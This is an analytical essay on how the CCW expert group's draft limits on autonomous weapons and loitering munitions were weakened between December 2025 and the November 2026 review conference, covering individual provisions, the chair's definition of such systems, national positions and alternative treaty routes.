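Each loitering munition can strike only once, so the cap on engagements matters mainly when an army launches many of them. The text lists the number of engagements as part of the scale of "the operation", so if an army launches 50 munitions together, the cap could limit how many of them may choose their own targets.

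The "and/or" in the fourth measure is a serious weakness. A munition with no self-destruct device complies if its operator can switch it off by radio, which the operator can't do under jamming. A munition with no radio link complies if it deactivates itself, and if its fuze needs the main battery, that happens when the battery runs flat. The ICRC's version is stricter because it requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation wherever supervision is not feasible.

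By July 2026, the list no longer included the fifth measure, the restriction on targets. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, describes four components of paragraph 36 of the draft report, which match the first four measures above. The ICRC objected to the removal of the restriction on targets and asked states to restore it.

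Losing the perimeter matters less than losing the restriction to military objects, because the July draft still included a limit on space, though a perimeter is easier to check because a munition is either inside it or outside it. The phrase "military objects" was loose drafting, since the usual legal term is "military objectives". But because a soldier is not an object, the December text, read literally, advised states not to use autonomous weapons against people at all. Nothing in the July draft replaced that advice.

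The table traces each limit through the texts. Its last column relies on descriptions of the final report by delegates and Human Rights Watch, who focused on what it had lost.

| Limit | 2023 report | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration and area | Limit duration and scope | Limit both | Kept | Not among the reported cuts |
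| Number of engagements | Not in the summary | Limit | Kept | Not among the reported cuts |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Not in the summary | Either or both | Kept as deactivation or neutralisation | Not among the reported cuts |
| Changes to the mission by the weapon itself | Not in the summary | None of significance without a human | Kept | Missing, according to France |
| Defined perimeter | Not in the summary | Included | Apparently gone | No report that states restored it |
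| Restriction to military objects | Limit types of target | Included | Gone, though limits on types of target stayed | No report that states restored it |

Limits that were not reported as cut were not necessarily kept. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the GGE finished, Brazil's delegate said that the final report contains "a baseline of measures" for control and human judgement. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of some practical guidance on how to apply them. Some of the July list therefore survived and some did not, but only the rule on mission parameters is clearly identified as cut.

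### The last week of drafting

The states also cut provisions that supported the limits. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons. It also refers only to IHL, whereas earlier drafts covered international law in general, including human rights law. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on such changes. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced them at the last minute.

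Leaving out design could matter a great deal for loitering munitions. A commander can set a shorter search time on the day of an attack, but can't add a self-destruct device or an independent geofence to a munition built without one. Rules that cover only use come too late to secure those protections, although a state could avoid the problem by refusing to buy a weapon it could not lawfully use.

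Brazil also said that the final report falls short of recognising the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The December text had stated that ban outright. The ban made the limits on time and area much stricter in practice, because an army that could not predict the effects of a six-hour search would have had to shorten the search or abandon it.

United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript for 3 September, records the chair explaining why he had removed a paragraph against making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in a text that was not a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He preferred to leave the matter to later negotiations. Armenia had also asked for text on the risks of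 transferring these weapons but did not get it.

### What paragraph 25 covers

Paragraph 25 describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The December version covered any combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to the United Nations transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software, the chair stated his understanding of the final wording for the record hours before the group adopted the report. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that the purpose a system was designed for and its primary function make no difference. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them.

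Paragraph 25 therefore covers a munition with an optional autonomous mode. Israel's Mini Harpy, which IAI offers with fully autonomous operation as an option, falls under it if the customer buys that option, even on a flight in which the operator approves the strike. A manufacturer could not avoid paragraph 25 by describing the autonomous mode as a backup for when the link fails. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, classifies a weapon by how it is intended to operate.

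A munition is harder to classify if its search software is installed but locked, and a technician can enable it with a code. The munition can't search when it leaves the factory, but it could a minute later. Treating it as capable of searching would be sensible, because otherwise adding a password would be enough to take a weapon outside the description. The same reasoning can't extend to every munition that might one day receive new software, because it would then cover almost any drone with a camera and a processor.

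The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category, and the system selects which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. For example, six trucks that an officer has seen parked in a yard would be a specific group, while "any truck in this district" would be a category. The Pentagon's glossary makes nearly the same distinction.

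According to another United Nations transcript, Nigeria had supported the paragraph because it concerns what a system can do, and had backed the chair's proposal to add the word "specific".

A description this broad is easy to accept while it has few consequences. Falling under paragraph 25 does not make a munition illegal, and if an operator approves each strike, its users should easily be able to show human judgement and control. The breadth would matter much more if states later banned the possession of anti-personnel autonomous weapons, because the ban could cover munitions whose search mode had never been switched on. The breadth also makes the description useful to inspectors, who can examine what a weapon can do but not what its owner intends.

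The chair's explanation may not last, because he gave it orally and paragraph 25 leaves room for future understandings. Colombia wants later work to build on both his statement and the report. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, asks in its subtitle whether the result is "Consensus Without Agreement".

### Türkiye's reading of paragraph 36(d)

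At the same meeting, Türkiye, whose company STM makes the Kargu-2, stated its understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation".

The paragraph numbers changed during the week, but 36(d) was probably the rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters. If so, Türkiye's reading is correct, because the rule restricted changes to the parameters but not what a munition did within them. If a soldier told a Kargu-2 to attack pick-up trucks within 5 km for 30 minutes, it could do so without changing its parameters. The rule would therefore have protected people only if the original parameters were narrow. The delegate's examples, navigation and self-protection, are also much milder than choosing a target, and the delegate did not say whether the permitted functions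 included attacking a person.

A week later, the French delegate said the final report contained no limits on such changes. States may therefore have dropped the rule during the last night, after Türkiye had explained its interpretation.

In the rest of the statement, Türkiye said that "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the word "must" in the text binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the detailed rules on attacks. It rejected any reading that would oblige manufacturers to share source code or training data, and it opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty.

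### What governments and campaigners want

The United States does not want a binding treaty, but it has not rejected the work. Its delegate praised paragraph 25 and the passages on human judgement as real advances. Its main concern in September was legal accuracy, since states belong to different treaties and careless wording might extend one state's obligation to all. The concern is legitimate, because the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but acting on it tends to remove the rules that go beyond what every state has already accepted. For the next stage, the Americans asked for several years, more sessions, subgroups on technical and legal questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

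The United States has also become warier of international rules on military AI. It backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against a similar one the following year, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats said the later resolution risked starting down an "unhelpful path" towards global governance.

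Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The reduction in harm is possible but untested. Letting each state decide is the most damaging of these positions to any common limit, because one government could require an operator's approval, another could settle for a search area drawn before launch, and both would say that they comply.

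Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the opponents of a binding instrument. India, which wants more deliberation, argues that states face different security conditions and warns against stigmatising new technology. China said it supports continuing to develop rules on emerging technologies within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

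Support for negotiations has grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in support, including 70 parties to the convention, or about 55% of its parties. Austria argued that without a treaty, governments would develop differing national interpretations that could undermine the law, and that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Mexico and New Zealand made similar arguments, and Mexico also pointed to the pace of the technology.

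Campaign groups were pragmatic about the text. Human Rights Watch wanted it to ban weapons that target people and to refer to human rights law, but told delegates that both could wait for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of such groups, also pressed states to start negotiating from the existing elements. This was a sensible tactic, since reopening the draft would have given its opponents more chances to cut it. It also meant that the strongest supporters of a ban on anti-personnel weapons accepted a starting text without one.

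Singapore raised the most difficult objection for all of them. Its delegate said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the main developers and users of these weapons refused to join. Supporters can answer that a treaty would still bind the states that join, and that each additional party would make the weapons harder to sell, but neither effect would have protected people in Zaporizhzhia from Russian Molniya drones.

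### The review conference of November 2026

There were two proposals for a treaty before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

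*Russian bid to sideline the EU* (Løvold, 2026) reports that diplomats had expected Russia to contest the right of observers such as the European Union to speak at the conference. On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal during the week, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark words that states have not agreed on.

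The most detailed account of the last night comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His newsletter plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, and some of his account comes from corridor talk, but the sequence of drafts is specific:

- on Friday afternoon, states would negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand;
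- it then became simply a "protocol";
- next came an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol";
- the presumption disappeared;
- at about 2:00 on Saturday, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions";
- by 3:30 they would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia had reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

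The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement". The Swiss have a point, since the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the wording does not commit states to include any limits. Any party can block a time limit during drafting and later block making the instrument binding. A state that wants no treaty therefore has good reason to prolong the process rather than refuse it.

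Even if states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons, it would take time to come into force. The amended mines protocol came into force 31 months after states adopted it. With the same delay, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would not bind anyone until the middle of 2031. At the pace of the war in Ukraine, where drones and jammers change within months, several generations of weapons would pass before then.

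### Routes outside the consensus rule

Before the conference, Panama had suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. A majority is 65 parties, and 70 already favour negotiations. Opponents could not use this process to stop negotiations from starting, but they could probably still block the protocol itself, because CCW conferences adopt protocols by consensus.

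The UN General Assembly can act by vote. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in one of its committees. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can set up treaty negotiations or adopt the resulting text itself. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Supporting the 2026 resolution does not commit a country to joining a treaty, however. Jurist cites a count by Stop Killer Robots during the review conference that found 98 states supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

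A group of willing governments could also negotiate independently, as supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans did. They could include a ban on targeting people without needing consent from Russia or the United States. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere, and Løvold agrees. The main obstacle is that some states that want rules also want to keep the major military powers in the talks. South Africa, which favours a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks out of the CCW for this reason, and South Korea feared that competing forums would produce incoherent norms.

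Two other channels are less promising for limits on particular weapons. Governments held their first informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says these could grow into a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

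An independent treaty would most clearly affect the states that make or buy loitering munitions and also want rules. They could adopt the perimeter and the restriction to military objects that disappeared from the GGE's drafts, and require self-destruction where the December text offered a choice. The treaty would affect other states more slowly and less certainly, as the recent withdrawals from the mine ban suggest, although even the 1907 convention on sea mines helped shape customary law. Supporters of a treaty have to decide whether they value that influence more than another two years of talks in which Russia has a veto.
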